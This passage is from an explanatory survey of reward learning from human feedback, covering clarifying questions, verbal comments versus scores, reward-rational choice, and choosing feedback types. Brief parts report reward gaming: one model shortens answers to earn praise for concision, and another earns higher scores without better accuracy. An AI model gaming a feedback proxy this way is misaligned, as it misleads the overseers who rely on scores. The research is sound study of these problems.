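An assistant that assumes such answers are accurate will overestimate the benefit of asking. Suppose the user's answer about the flight matches what they would be happy with only 70% of the time. Even if the assistant allows for this, it will still choose wrongly 30% of the time, compared with 40% if it doesn't ask. The question saves $5 on average, so after subtracting the cost of asking, it is worth $2 instead of $17. Showing the user two complete itineraries might work better, because people can react to the details without having to predict what they will like.

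The wording of a question can also influence the answer. For example, "Would you like to avoid a tiring stopover?" invites a "yes". Li, Tamkin and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-4's questions had changed people's preferences. They found no difference between the average later judgements of people who had answered the questions and those of people who had written a paragraph, but shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Questions might also affect how carefully people check the result, and *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes an experiment with mistakes planted in an assistant's responses.

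Dong and colleagues use closed questions because multiple-choice answers are easier to predict. But multiple-choice questions can omit the option the user wants. Someone who would rather take the train to Lisbon may still choose between a nonstop flight and a cheap one if the assistant offers only those.

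## Learning from written comments without reducing them to a score

Someone reading a chatbot's solution to a maths problem might comment, "Correct but too long, and the second step is unclear." From this comment, the model can learn to keep its answer, cut some words and rewrite the second step. If the system converts the comment to 6 out of 10, the model learns only that the solution was middling. A short, clear solution with a mistake in the last line might also get a 6.

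*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two more problems with converting comments to scores. Some comments, such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", don't correspond to any obvious number. Scores from different tasks also don't share a scale, because praise is easier to earn on a simple maths problem than on a hard programming task.

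### What to do now and what is good in general

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) shows when an instruction ("cut this paragraph") is more useful than a description ("I prefer short answers").

In their setting, a guide advises a tourist who is picking mushrooms. The tourist visits a series of patches and picks one of three mushrooms in each. This is a contextual bandit, a task in which each choice earns a reward but has no effect on what comes next. Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value, blue subtracts 2, spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. Being red or solid doesn't change the value.

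The guide knows these values and can see the first patch, but can send only one message. After an instruction, the tourist takes the named mushroom if the patch has one and otherwise picks at random. After a description, which gives the value of one feature, the tourist usually picks the mushroom that now looks best. If the tourist visits H patches, a message is worth

U = (1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in other patches.

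Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). The model then gives these average rewards per patch:

| Message | 1 patch | 2 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the spotted red one | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Spots are worth +1 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Green is worth +2 | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The instruction to pick the spotted red mushroom is best if the tourist visits only this patch, but only a third of possible patches contain one. The description of green is useless here but helps in about three quarters of other patches. Descriptions therefore become more valuable the longer the learner acts alone.

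The learner can also draw conclusions from the guide's choice of message:

P(values | message) ∝ P(values) × P(message | values, H).

If the learner doesn't know H, it can consider several possible values. An instruction suggests that the guide was thinking mainly about the current patch, so the learner should be cautious about applying it elsewhere.

In an experiment, 99 people each advised 28 tourists. They mostly chose instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting more. A learner that took the messages literally would have earned an average of 0.79 out of a possible 1.75 in later patches. One that inferred both the values and how many patches the adviser was planning for would have earned 0.94. A single message also reduced the reward a learner missed over its first 25 picks from 12.1 to about 9.6. But people chose their messages from menus, so the learner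 never had to interpret free text.

### Asking for a favourable comment

Luo and colleagues train a language model on the comments themselves. They call the result a feedback-conditional policy, because the model writes its answer with a comment already in view. The method has an offline stage (steps 1 to 3) and an online stage (steps 4 and 5):

1. The model writes eight solutions to each problem. The researchers drop problems that it always or never solves, and keep one right and one wrong solution to each of the others.
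2. GPT-5-nano comments on each solution.
3. The program puts the comment in front of the problem and trains the model to produce the solution that received it.
4. The program puts a favourable comment in front of each problem, and the model writes new solutions.
5. GPT-5-nano comments on these solutions, the model trains on the new pairs, and the program returns to step 4.

After training, a user can put the comment they would like to give in front of a new problem. In theory, the model learns

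P(solution | problem, comment) ∝ P(solution | problem) × P(comment | problem, solution).

Suppose the original model writes a short correct solution 10% of the time, a long correct one 40% of the time and a wrong one 50% of the time, and GPT-5-nano would generate the comment "correct and concise" for these with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.02. Multiplying each solution's probability by that of the comment, then rescaling the products to sum to 100%, gives about 62%, 31% and 8%. Asking for that comment therefore makes a short correct solution about six times as likely.

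Step 5 uses fresh comments because the model's output doesn't always match the favourable comment. If the model rambles when asked to be concise, the new comment describes the rambling, and the model learns to associate that solution with it.

The table compares this method with GRPO, which trains on scores that also come from GPT-5-nano. GRPO reinforces the solutions that score above the average for the same problem.

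| Training | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Comments, offline stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Correct solutions only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Comments, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |
| Scores | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Correct solutions, then scores | 37.1% | 47.5% |

Training on comments with both stages did about as well as the best score-based training. The researchers chose reasoning tasks because scores work especially well there. This made the test demanding, but it doesn't show whether comments are better for qualities such as tone.

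The model used the comments. On one maths test, its accuracy was 68.5% with a favourable comment in front of each problem and 17.1% with a very unfavourable one. But when the program prompted it for concise solutions, the model wrote shorter ones, received praise for being concise, and wrote even shorter ones. The researchers had to remove comments about length, so this method couldn't safely use the information that a solution was too long.

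Despite the paper's title, the researchers used scores in training to select the favourable comments, and they used correctness to choose solutions in step 1. No person wrote any of the comments. Maths accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower when GPT-5-nano imitated the vaguer comments of ordinary users than when it imitated a professional reviewer.

### Rereading an answer in the light of a comment

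Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use what people write next in ordinary conversations. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model adds that water is wet, and the user complains. The program then shows the model the complaint and recalculates the probability of each token in its original reply. The training signal for each token is

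log [P(token | conversation and next message) / P(token | conversation)].

If the complaint reduces a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.05, the signal is ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. The probability of "yes" hardly changes, so training has little effect on it. A next message on an unrelated subject changes few probabilities, so the model learns little from it.

The researchers trained four models on about 14,000 conversations containing comments from real people, though those people were responding to older models. On AlpacaEval, a general test of chatbot replies, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.3% to 51.9%. A model half that size improved from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard maths and programming questions. The researchers warn that the method can't distinguish useful complaints from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe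 behaviour.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, have the model revise its answer after a critique, then train it to give the revised answer on the first attempt. Critiques carry more information than a one-bit reward and are easier to collect than demonstrations. On puzzles about knights and knaves, the model solved 80% after this training and 37% after ordinary GRPO. On a maths test, it scored 54.8% after this training and 52.6% after GRPO. A second version, which trained the model to predict the critique, reached 88% on the puzzles and 56.7% on the maths test.

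The researchers tested whether the wording mattered by replacing each critique with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect. This version did worse. But the critic model had 235 billion parameters and the learner had 8 billion, so some of the improvement may have come from the critic's greater knowledge. The method still uses rewards to decide how strongly to reinforce each revised answer.

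A critique that follows the model's own reasoning may work better than a reference solution. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, found that step-by-step critiques beat GRPO by 16.11 percentage points and beat showing the model a reference solution by 5.27. Because a reference solution is worded differently throughout, it pushes the model to change even the steps it got right. If a critique says that only the second step is unclear, it doesn't push the model to change the first and third.

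### Comments against equally frequent scores

An experiment can overstate the value of comments if it gives them after many actions but gives a reward only at the end. *FOSSIL* (McCallum, Parekh and Suglia, 2025) avoided this by giving comments and scores about equally often.

The agents had to find and move coloured objects in a simulated grid of rooms. About a third of the training examples followed efficient routes. In the rest, a program replaced some actions with random ones, and a planner then recovered from the mistakes. Another program commented when an agent did something notable, such as picking up the wrong object or walking into a closed door. It used a template to judge the action and explain the judgement. The agent received these comments as extra input while learning to predict the next action, so it could learn from a mistake without copying it.

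| Feedback on imperfect examples | New combinations of colour and shape | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1% | 39.1% |
| Scores | 69.6% | 65.8% |
| Comments | 68.0% | 62.8% |
| Both | 70.3% | 64.0% |

Feedback made a large difference to performance, but whether it came as comments or scores mattered little. One likely reason is that the same rules produced both, so the wording may have added little information. Performance collapsed when the researchers withheld the comments during testing or replaced them with random sentences. Agents that had trained on both comments and scores, and had also learned to predict the comments, kept 70–80% of their performance. McCallum and colleagues expect comments to be more expensive to collect than scores in many real tasks.

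In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict comments that described the stage of the task, whether the action was good, and how to move. They then trained a simulated robot to choose actions that would earn the same comments as an expert's. This worked better than reducing each comment to a number or to a few categories.

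| Task | Expert demonstrations only | Number | Categories | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing two blocks | 34.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% | 47.2% |
| Putting a lid on a box | 54.8% | 63.6% | 82.0% | 80.4% |
| Hammering a nail | 96.0% | 90.0% | 75.6% | 99.2% |

On the box task, categories did as well as sentences, which suggests that the robot benefited more from separate judgements than from language itself. Sentences did better on the other two tasks.

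The content of the comments also had to be right. A program wrote the comments above using hand-written rules. When the AI model o4-mini wrote them instead, success with the box fell to 55.2%, about the same as with comments shuffled at random. o4-mini's advice on movement matched the program's only 18.8% of the time.

### Comments that become scores again

Some systems use comments to train a better reward model, which then scores the learner's replies or picks the better of two. The reward model can write a critique of both replies before choosing. But with only two options, it can easily choose correctly for bad reasons, and training that rewards only the correct choice would reinforce those reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) addresses this by rewarding the model for critiques that resemble a person's.

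Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, object that this reduces the person's critique to a number. Their team, from Tsinghua University and the technology company Tencent, instead trained a second model to list the key points a good critique should cover. If the reward model's critique gets m points right, omits u and misstates e, it scores

2m / (2m + u + 2e).

For example, three correct points, one omission and one mistake give a score of 6/9, or 0.67. The program adds this score to the reward only if the reward model also chose the better reply. If the reward model chose wrongly in every attempt, the program shows it which points it missed or misstated, without revealing the answer, and prompts it to try again.

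People had written critiques for 12,000 of the 60,000 comparisons in the training data. The 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 69.2% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 65.9% when training rewarded only the choice and 66.3% when it rewarded similarity to human critiques. Human comments can therefore improve a judge even when they cover only a fifth of the comparisons. But a chatbot trained with this judge would still receive only the judge's verdicts, without the comment that its second step was unclear.

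### Polite, uninformed and personal comments

People often thank an assistant that has failed. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated what happens when a small model trains every night on the attempts its users seemed to like. A separate model scored the users' reactions as 0, 20, 80 or 100, or marked them as unclear. One version scored polite resignation as success, and three of its five runs collapsed. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes, but their performance had declined by day 60 because there were too few clear verdicts to learn from.

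Reading the comments correctly didn't help when users were misinformed. In a customer service task, customers couldn't see whether the assistant had carried out their request. The comment reader interpreted their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the assistant had failed and the customer had thanked it. A clarifying question wouldn't have helped, because the customer didn't know the answer. All the users were simulated, so these figures don't show how often real people thank an assistant that has failed.

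Even a sincere, accurate comment may apply to only one person. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The comment helps a model answer this user, but the model shouldn't learn to give everyone vegan recipes. In a collection of real conversations, an AI model judged that only 47.9% of critical comments should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

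### The case for scores

A developer can average a thousand scores, compare two versions of a model and test whether the difference is due to chance. To do the same with written comments, the developer must first sort or summarise them, and each step can introduce errors. A score also makes it easier to check what the training rewarded. But an average can hide opposite complaints. If half the users find the answers too long and half find them too short, the developer can tell from the average that something is wrong, but not that the two groups need different answers.

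Scores can also be a misleading check on training. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, the model trained on GPT-5-nano's scores eventually earned higher scores than the one trained on comments, but was no more accurate at maths.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a similar problem when AI judges compare answers. They asked models to improve replies that real users had criticised, with and without showing them the criticism. Seeing the criticism raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. Another model then compared the two revisions without seeing the criticism. When only the revision made with the criticism fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

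An AI model also decided which problems counted as fixed, and on these real conversations its decisions agreed only weakly with a person's. The researchers therefore repeated the test with errors they had planted, where its decisions agreed well with people's. The criticism again helped both models fix more errors. The judge preferred the corrected reply 81% of the time for the small model, but only 55% for the large one.

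## Combining several kinds of feedback and choosing among them

Over a week, the owner of a table-laying robot might demonstrate a place setting, choose between two videos, push the robot's arm away from a glass and hit the off switch. All four actions are evidence about the same reward. If the robot learned from each with a separate method, it would have four reward models and no rule for resolving disagreements between them. It needs a common scale for weighing the different kinds of feedback, which would also let it work out which kind to ask for next.

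### Every message as a choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every message as a choice from a set of options. Sometimes the teacher can see the options, as when comparing two videos. More often the options are implicit. Someone who demonstrates a task could have performed it in many other ways, and someone who switches a robot off could have left it alone.

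A reward function scores trajectories, but a push or a sentence is not a trajectory. The method therefore needs a grounding function that maps each option to the trajectory or range of trajectories it stands for.

| Message | What the teacher could have chosen | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of the two trajectories on offer | Itself |
| Demonstration | Any trajectory the teacher could have shown | Itself |
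| Correction | Any push | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly by that push |
| Switching off | Switching off, or doing nothing | Staying put from now on, or finishing the plan |
| Instruction | Any instruction the teacher might have given | All the trajectories that comply with it |
| Praise or blame | Either one | What the robot did (praise), or what the teacher had expected (blame) |

The probability that the teacher picks option c is then

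P(c | R) = exp(β × E[R(c)]) / Σ exp(β × E[R(c′)]),

where E[R(c)] is the average reward of the trajectories that c stands for, the sum runs over all the options, and β is the rationality coefficient. With two trajectories as the options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

The formula lets a robot learn from being switched off, rather than treat it only as a command to stop. Suppose the owner presses the off switch just before the robot's elbow reaches a wine glass. The robot compares two trajectories, standing still and finishing the movement, and infers that finishing would have been worse. It can then avoid similar movements in future.

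The same reasoning applies to instructions. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still, but an owner who wanted that would probably have said so. The robot can infer this by considering what else the owner could have said. Jeon and colleagues also apply the formula to rooms. If a carpet lies between the door and the kitchen and nobody has ever walked on it, the people who live there have presumably chosen to walk round it.

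Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential formula above by assuming that people settle for options that are good enough, so that their choices fall short of the best reward by ε on average. Many probability distributions fit that description. The formula is the one with the highest entropy, which means it adds no further assumptions, and a larger ε gives a smaller β. This is a good reason to use the formula when nothing else is known about the teacher, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

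### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a robot starts with two equally likely candidate rewards, one for an owner who values speed and one for an owner who values care. The quick route is worth 1 more than the careful route under the speed reward and 1 less under the care reward. The owner picks the careful route.

If β = 2, an owner who values care would make this choice 88% of the time and one who values speed would make it 12% of the time, so the click raises the robot's belief in the care reward from 50% to 88%. If the owner is a less reliable teacher, with β = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, and the same click raises the belief only to 62%.

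To combine several messages, the robot multiplies their probabilities:

P(all messages | R) = P(c₁ | R) × P(c₂ | R) × … × P(cₙ | R),

where each factor has its own set of options, its own grounding and its own β. In this example, each message shifts the logarithm of the odds by β, towards care or towards speed. Imagine that the owner picks the careful route in a comparison, where β is 2, and then gives the robot three clumsy pushes that each favour speed, with a β of 0.5. The total is 2 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the robot should still lean towards care, at 62%. A robot that assumed β = 1 for everything would get 1 − 3 = −2 and be 88% sure that the owner values speed.

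Jeon and colleagues illustrate how to combine three kinds of feedback, using a robot arm whose reward depends on efficiency and on its distances from a person and a table. A designer first writes a reward formula that works in two training scenes. Many other rewards would produce the same behaviour there, but in two new scenes some of them take the arm too close to the person. The designer then improves one of the robot's trajectories and answers one comparison. Every reward consistent with all three pieces of feedback produces the right trajectory in all four scenes. Because the researchers knew the true reward and gave the feedback without mistakes, the example shows how different channels can complement each other, but not how often they do.

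Multiplying the probabilities of the messages assumes that they are independent once the reward is known. This is reasonable if the robot chooses which kind of feedback to request. If the teacher chooses, the choice is also evidence about the reward. For example, a teacher who hits the off switch when they could have nudged the robot's arm probably saw no nudge that would have helped.

Jeon and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid with patches of lava, where the teacher could correct the robot or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was best. A robot that considered that the teacher could have corrected it instead became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, the teacher corrected the robot, which could infer that reaching the goal mattered because the teacher hadn't switched it off. As a result, it earned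 more reward in new environments, and its advantage grew the more reliably the teacher picked the best channel. But when the teacher picked a channel at random, a robot that drew inferences from the choice made worse decisions than one that ignored it. Real owners may well fall somewhere in between, since they might press the off switch only because it was nearer than the robot's arm.

### How reliable is each channel?

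Many systems set β to 1, often by leaving it out of the formula, and use the same value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, asked whether this matters. People may answer comparisons almost perfectly but make mistakes when demonstrating a task on a robot that is hard to steer, so one value may not suit both.

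To estimate β, they give the teacher a known reward, such as "red squares are good and blue ones bad", and ask for feedback consistent with it. Because the reward is known, the learner can find the value of β that makes the teacher's actual feedback most probable. In simulations on small grids, the learner estimated β from four known rewards, with five pieces of feedback for each, and then inferred an unknown reward from five more. When the simulated teacher made many mistakes, the estimated β gave much better results than the default of 1, and about as good as those from the true value.

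Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, as the speed and care example shows. A teacher with a β of 0.5 gives the wrong answer 38% of the time, so about one time in seven their first two answers are both wrong. A learner that assumes β = 2 then assigns 98% probability to the wrong reward. A learner that assumes β = 0.5 assigns it 73%, and a few more answers can still correct this. If the teacher is reliable and the learner assumes too low a β, the learner still moves toward the right reward, but more slowly.

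Ghosal and colleagues proved two general versions of this. If the teacher makes a poor choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. If the teacher never makes a mistake, the true reward always remains among the best-fitting ones, whatever β the learner assumes. The second result doesn't guarantee that the learner learns anything, because at β = 0 every reward fits equally well. They advise erring on the low side when there is no good estimate of β.

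People's mistakes are often systematic, but β describes only random ones. The researchers therefore simulated teachers who were short-sighted, who paid attention only to the most intense moments, or who were too optimistic or pessimistic. Fitting β helped with the first two kinds, though often much less than knowing the exact bias would have. It didn't help with optimists or pessimists. One difference was that the best β for a short-sighted teacher stayed about the same from one reward to the next, so an estimate from practice carried over, while the best β for an optimist varied.

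Seven people then took part in a study in a similar grid world. Each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards, and the controls for demonstrating were deliberately slippery. For each reward, the researchers estimated β from that person's feedback on the other four. Using these estimates improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was especially large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

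Outside a laboratory, it may be hard to get people to give feedback in support of a preference they don't have. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a system could instead estimate β and the reward together from ordinary feedback. That would be harder, because a surprising answer could come from a careless teacher or from one who wants something unusual.

### Options the teacher never had

The formula also needs the right set of options. When the teacher compares two videos, the options are known, but when the teacher gives a demonstration, the robot has to guess what else they could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging and never notices the cheaper bag beside it, which holds more peanuts but has dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper considered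 both bags will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

With the same numbers as before, if two candidate rewards disagree by 1 about which bag is better and β = 2, the purchase raises the robot's belief that the shopper prefers the flashy bag from 50% to 88%. But the correct set contains only one bag, which the shopper would have bought whatever they preferred, so the belief should stay at 50%. Assuming a lower β would reduce the error, but the robot would also learn less from every other purchase.

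Freedman and colleagues tested how different mistakes about the teacher's options affect a robot's reward. A simulated teacher demonstrated the best path among its options through a grid with lava, and the robot interpreted that path using the wrong set of options. The table shows the average reward the robot lost compared with using the right set, over 24 cases for each kind of mistake.

| Does the teacher have the best option? | The robot's assumed set | Average loss |
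|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Overlaps with the true set | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.228 |
| No | Overlaps with the true set | 2.059 |

When the teacher had the best option, the mistakes did almost no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this must be true for sets that are too small or too large. If the teacher would demonstrate the same path from either set, swapping the two sets turns a loss into an equal gain.

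The last row contains the worst failures. In one example, the teacher knew only two paths, both long and full of lava, and demonstrated the slightly better one. The robot assumed the teacher was choosing from a set that left out the worse path and included several shorter paths with less lava. The demonstrated path was the worst in that set, so the robot inferred that the teacher wanted to spend as long as possible in lava. Such cases were rare. The median loss was zero in every row, and a few very large losses, up to 24.7, produced the high average.

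Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, because a set that includes everything the teacher could have done usually also includes something worse than what they did. This would prevent most of the disasters but not the mistake about the peanuts, which comes from a set that is too large. The robot can sometimes detect that its set is wrong, for instance when the teacher does something outside the set, and fall back on a safe default.

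Random sets are also an artificial test. In the one test based on a plausible human habit, the teacher considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to read "goal" as the place to finish. The robot assumed that the teacher had also considered paths that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. This wrong assumption worsened its result by 0.666.

### Six kinds of feedback in ten environments

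*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a neural network can learn from different channels, using six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments. Six of the environments involved learning to move a simulated body, such as a running cheetah or a humanoid, three involved driving, and one was a task for a robot arm. The researchers generated the feedback from each environment's true reward, which they knew, and from expert agents they had already trained.

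| Feedback | How the program produced it |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for up to 50 steps of behaviour, based on the true reward |
| Comparison | The better of two stretches of behaviour |
| Demonstration | An expert's behaviour, which the reward model learned to rank above random behaviour |
| Correction | An expert's behaviour from the same starting point, ranked above the agent's |
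| Description | The average true reward for a group of similar states and actions |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups |

For each kind of feedback, the researchers trained reward models on datasets built from 10,000 stretches of behaviour or 10,000 groups, then trained new agents on those models. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, but demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons in many environments. In three environments, some agents performed as well as the experts.

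The researchers also added random errors to the feedback. Reward models trained on descriptions were affected least, while those trained on ratings and comparisons drifted further from the true reward. Moderate errors sometimes led to better agents, especially with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that the errors mostly affected pairs that were almost equally good, causing the reward model to rely more on clear differences.

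Descriptions succeeded, but each one in this simulation was a number taken directly from the true reward and applied to a narrow range of situations. Nobody could give 10,000 of those. When an owner says that wooden tables need a special cleaner, the robot has to work out which situations the remark covers and how much it matters, and the simulation skipped both steps.

A reward model can closely resemble the true reward and still train a poor agent, as happened with a four-legged robot. With a humanoid, demonstrations led to nearly expert behaviour even though the learned reward had little in common with the true one. A test that only checks how well a channel recovers the reward may therefore pick the wrong channel.

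Metz and colleagues combined the channels by averaging the predictions of all six reward models. With the cheetah, the resulting agent did as well as the one trained on the best single kind of feedback. With a two-legged walker, it did no better than the average of the six single-feedback agents, and sometimes worse. Giving more weight to the models with lower estimated uncertainty didn't solve the problem, possibly because the uncertainty estimates were poor.

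In an earlier trial with the cheetah, the researchers had combined only some of the channels. Corrections were the worst channel in that trial, and every pair without them did better than either of its members alone. A bad channel can pull down an average. Jeon and colleagues instead multiply probabilities, fitting one reward to all the messages at once, so a channel with a low β has little influence on the result. Metz and colleagues averaged six finished models, so their mixed results are not a test of that approach.

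### Why enough comparisons can beat demonstrations

A theoretical result seems to contradict the finding that other channels can match or beat comparisons. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that comparisons leave less doubt about the reward than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops do. They measure doubt by the share of possible reward functions that still fit the feedback, which shrinks like a version space as answers arrive.

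The proof depends on which preferences each channel can express. Suppose there are four routes from the door to the table, and the owner likes them in the order A, B, C, D. A demonstration of route A shows that A is at least as good as B, C and D. Because the owner always takes A, more demonstrations from the door never show whether B is better than C, which the robot will need to know if chairs block A and D. Comparisons can rank all six pairs of routes. They can also cover routes that start in different rooms, while a correction only compares routes with the same start, and an emergency stop only compares stopping with continuing along the same route.

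Comparisons can express everything the other three channels can, and more. With unlimited comparisons, the rewards that still fit are therefore a subset of those left by any of the other three. To show that this subset is strictly smaller, Larian and colleagues have to assume that at least one comparison the other channels can't express gives the learner new information, which is true in most environments.

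The order changes when feedback is limited. In the four-route example, one demonstration is as informative as three comparisons. Larian and colleagues measured the effect in a small grid world with budgets from 1 to 20 queries. Demonstrations narrowed the set of possible rewards the most at every budget. Comparisons narrowed it far less at first but nearly as much at 15 to 20 queries, while additional corrections and emergency stops soon made little difference.

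The proofs and the simulations by Metz and colleagues differ in four main ways:

- **Amount of feedback.** The proofs allow the teacher to compare every possible pair of trajectories. Metz and colleagues sampled from a limited collection, and many pairs in it may have revealed the same thing.
- **Form of the reward.** The proofs assume a weighted sum of known features. Metz and colleagues trained neural networks, which had to discover the relevant patterns for themselves.
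- **Use of demonstrations.** In the proofs, a demonstration beats every alternative from the same starting point. The neural networks only learned to rank it above random behaviour, which throws away much of what it could teach.
- **Measure of success.** The proofs count the rewards that remain possible, and Metz and colleagues measured how well an agent performed after training.

The proofs also assume a teacher who never makes a mistake, and they don't cover descriptions, the channel that did best in the simulations. So the two results are compatible. The proofs give the limit of what a system could learn from each channel, and a system with a few dozen answers from a real person is far from that limit.

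Larian and colleagues also proved that unlimited feedback of every kind can still leave the reward uncertain if it all comes from one environment. For example, if a laptop and a cup always stand side by side in the owner's kitchen, every path that avoids one avoids the other by the same distance. No demonstration, comparison or push there can show which one the owner cares about. A single piece of feedback from a second kitchen, where the two stand apart, could reveal which.

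The teaching method HSCOT first picks a small set of environments that together make all the useful distinctions possible, then picks messages within them. The experiments used two groups of 50 simulated grids, one group with lava, and held back ten grids from each for testing. With every kind of feedback, the learned rewards produced perfect or nearly perfect behaviour in the test grids. The same number of messages spread at random produced worse results.

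When messages were chosen at random, the robot learned more about the lava grids from emergency stops than from comparisons. The simulated teacher pressed the button just before the robot walked into lava, so the stops gave information about what mattered most, whereas two random trajectories seldom differed in how much lava they touched. The weakest channel in theory can therefore work well when the timing of its messages is informative. A robot can't use HSCOT to choose its questions, because HSCOT requires a teacher who already knows the exact reward.

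### Choosing the kind of question

A learner that doesn't know the reward can choose the kind of question in the same way as it chooses the content. The probability formula gives every message an information gain in bits, so the learner can compare a request for a demonstration directly with a comparison query:

1. For each kind of question, it finds the version with the highest expected information gain, using the options, the grounding and the β for that kind.
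2. It divides the gain by what the question will cost the teacher, for example in seconds.
3. It asks the question with the highest score, updates its belief and starts again.

Dividing by the teacher's effort suits a teacher with a fixed amount of time. If the designer can express that effort in bits, the learner can subtract it instead and use the stopping rule described earlier.

Jeon and colleagues tested the choice between demonstrations and comparisons on simulated grids, without counting the teacher's time. Each method had ten queries, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 different true rewards. Demonstrations taught the learner a lot at first but soon added little. Comparisons taught it more slowly but eventually gave a more precise answer. A learner that could use both started with demonstrations and then switched to comparisons, which gave it much of the speed of demonstrations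 and the precision of comparisons. Other researchers already used this order as a rule of thumb. As in the proofs by Larian and colleagues, though, the simulated teacher never made a mistake.

Ghosal and colleagues found that the best kind of question depends on β, even if β is the same for every kind. Demonstrations carried the most information when the teacher was reliable, but comparisons carried more when the teacher made many mistakes. The second result is surprising because a demonstration is a choice among far more options than a comparison.

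Suppose a robot can take 16 routes and knows that its owner's favourite is one of four of them. The favourite is worth 1 and every other route is worth 0. The robot can ask the owner for a demonstration, which takes 30 seconds, or ask the owner to compare two of the four candidates, which takes 10 seconds.

| β | Demonstration | Comparison | Demonstration, per minute | Comparison, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
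| 5 | 1.69 bits | 0.47 bits | 3.4 bits | 2.8 bits |
| 3 | 0.81 bits | 0.36 bits | 1.6 bits | 2.2 bits |
| 1 | 0.05 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.1 bits | 0.5 bits |

At β = 5, the owner demonstrates their favourite 91% of the time, so one demonstration is nearly enough to identify it. At β = 1, they do so only 15% of the time, and about two thirds of their demonstrations follow one of the 12 routes that give the robot no information. A comparison excludes those 12 routes, so even an unreliable answer gives the robot some information. At β = 3, a demonstration carries more than twice as much information as a comparison but takes three times as long, so comparisons are the better use of the owner's time.

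A wrong β can therefore lead the learner to ask the wrong kind of question and then to misread the answer. Ghosal and colleagues separated the two effects in a simulation where the teacher was very good at comparisons (β = 10) and very bad at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A learner that assumed β = 1 for both tended to ask for the wrong kind of feedback, and correcting the β it used to choose questions made a large difference. In another simulation, where the default of 1 was too high for every channel and demonstrations were the most reliable, correcting the β used to interpret the answers mattered more. Starting with demonstrations makes sense only for teachers who can demonstrate well.

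Whether a question is suitable depends on much more than bits and seconds. Cakmak and Thomaz, in their 2011 paper on mixed queries, had already listed other things a robot should consider. It should weigh its own time as well as the teacher's, the physical effort, and the risk of trying a new movement. It should favour questions that follow naturally from the last one, because people find it tiring to jump between subjects. In the pouring task, for instance, it should ask everything about how pouring starts before asking how it ends. It should also adapt to the teacher, by requesting more demonstrations from someone who gives smooth ones quickly and asking fewer questions of any kind the teacher finds annoying.

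They also described how one kind of question can make another more useful. The robot could ask whether the height of the bottle matters at the start of pouring. If the answer is "no", it can next ask about a starting position at a very different height, expecting a "yes" that covers many new positions. If height does matter, it can ask about positions close to the ones it knows and find the boundary quickly. A learner that scores each question separately would miss some of this value. Cakmak and Thomaz had not yet built or tested a robot that used their proposal.

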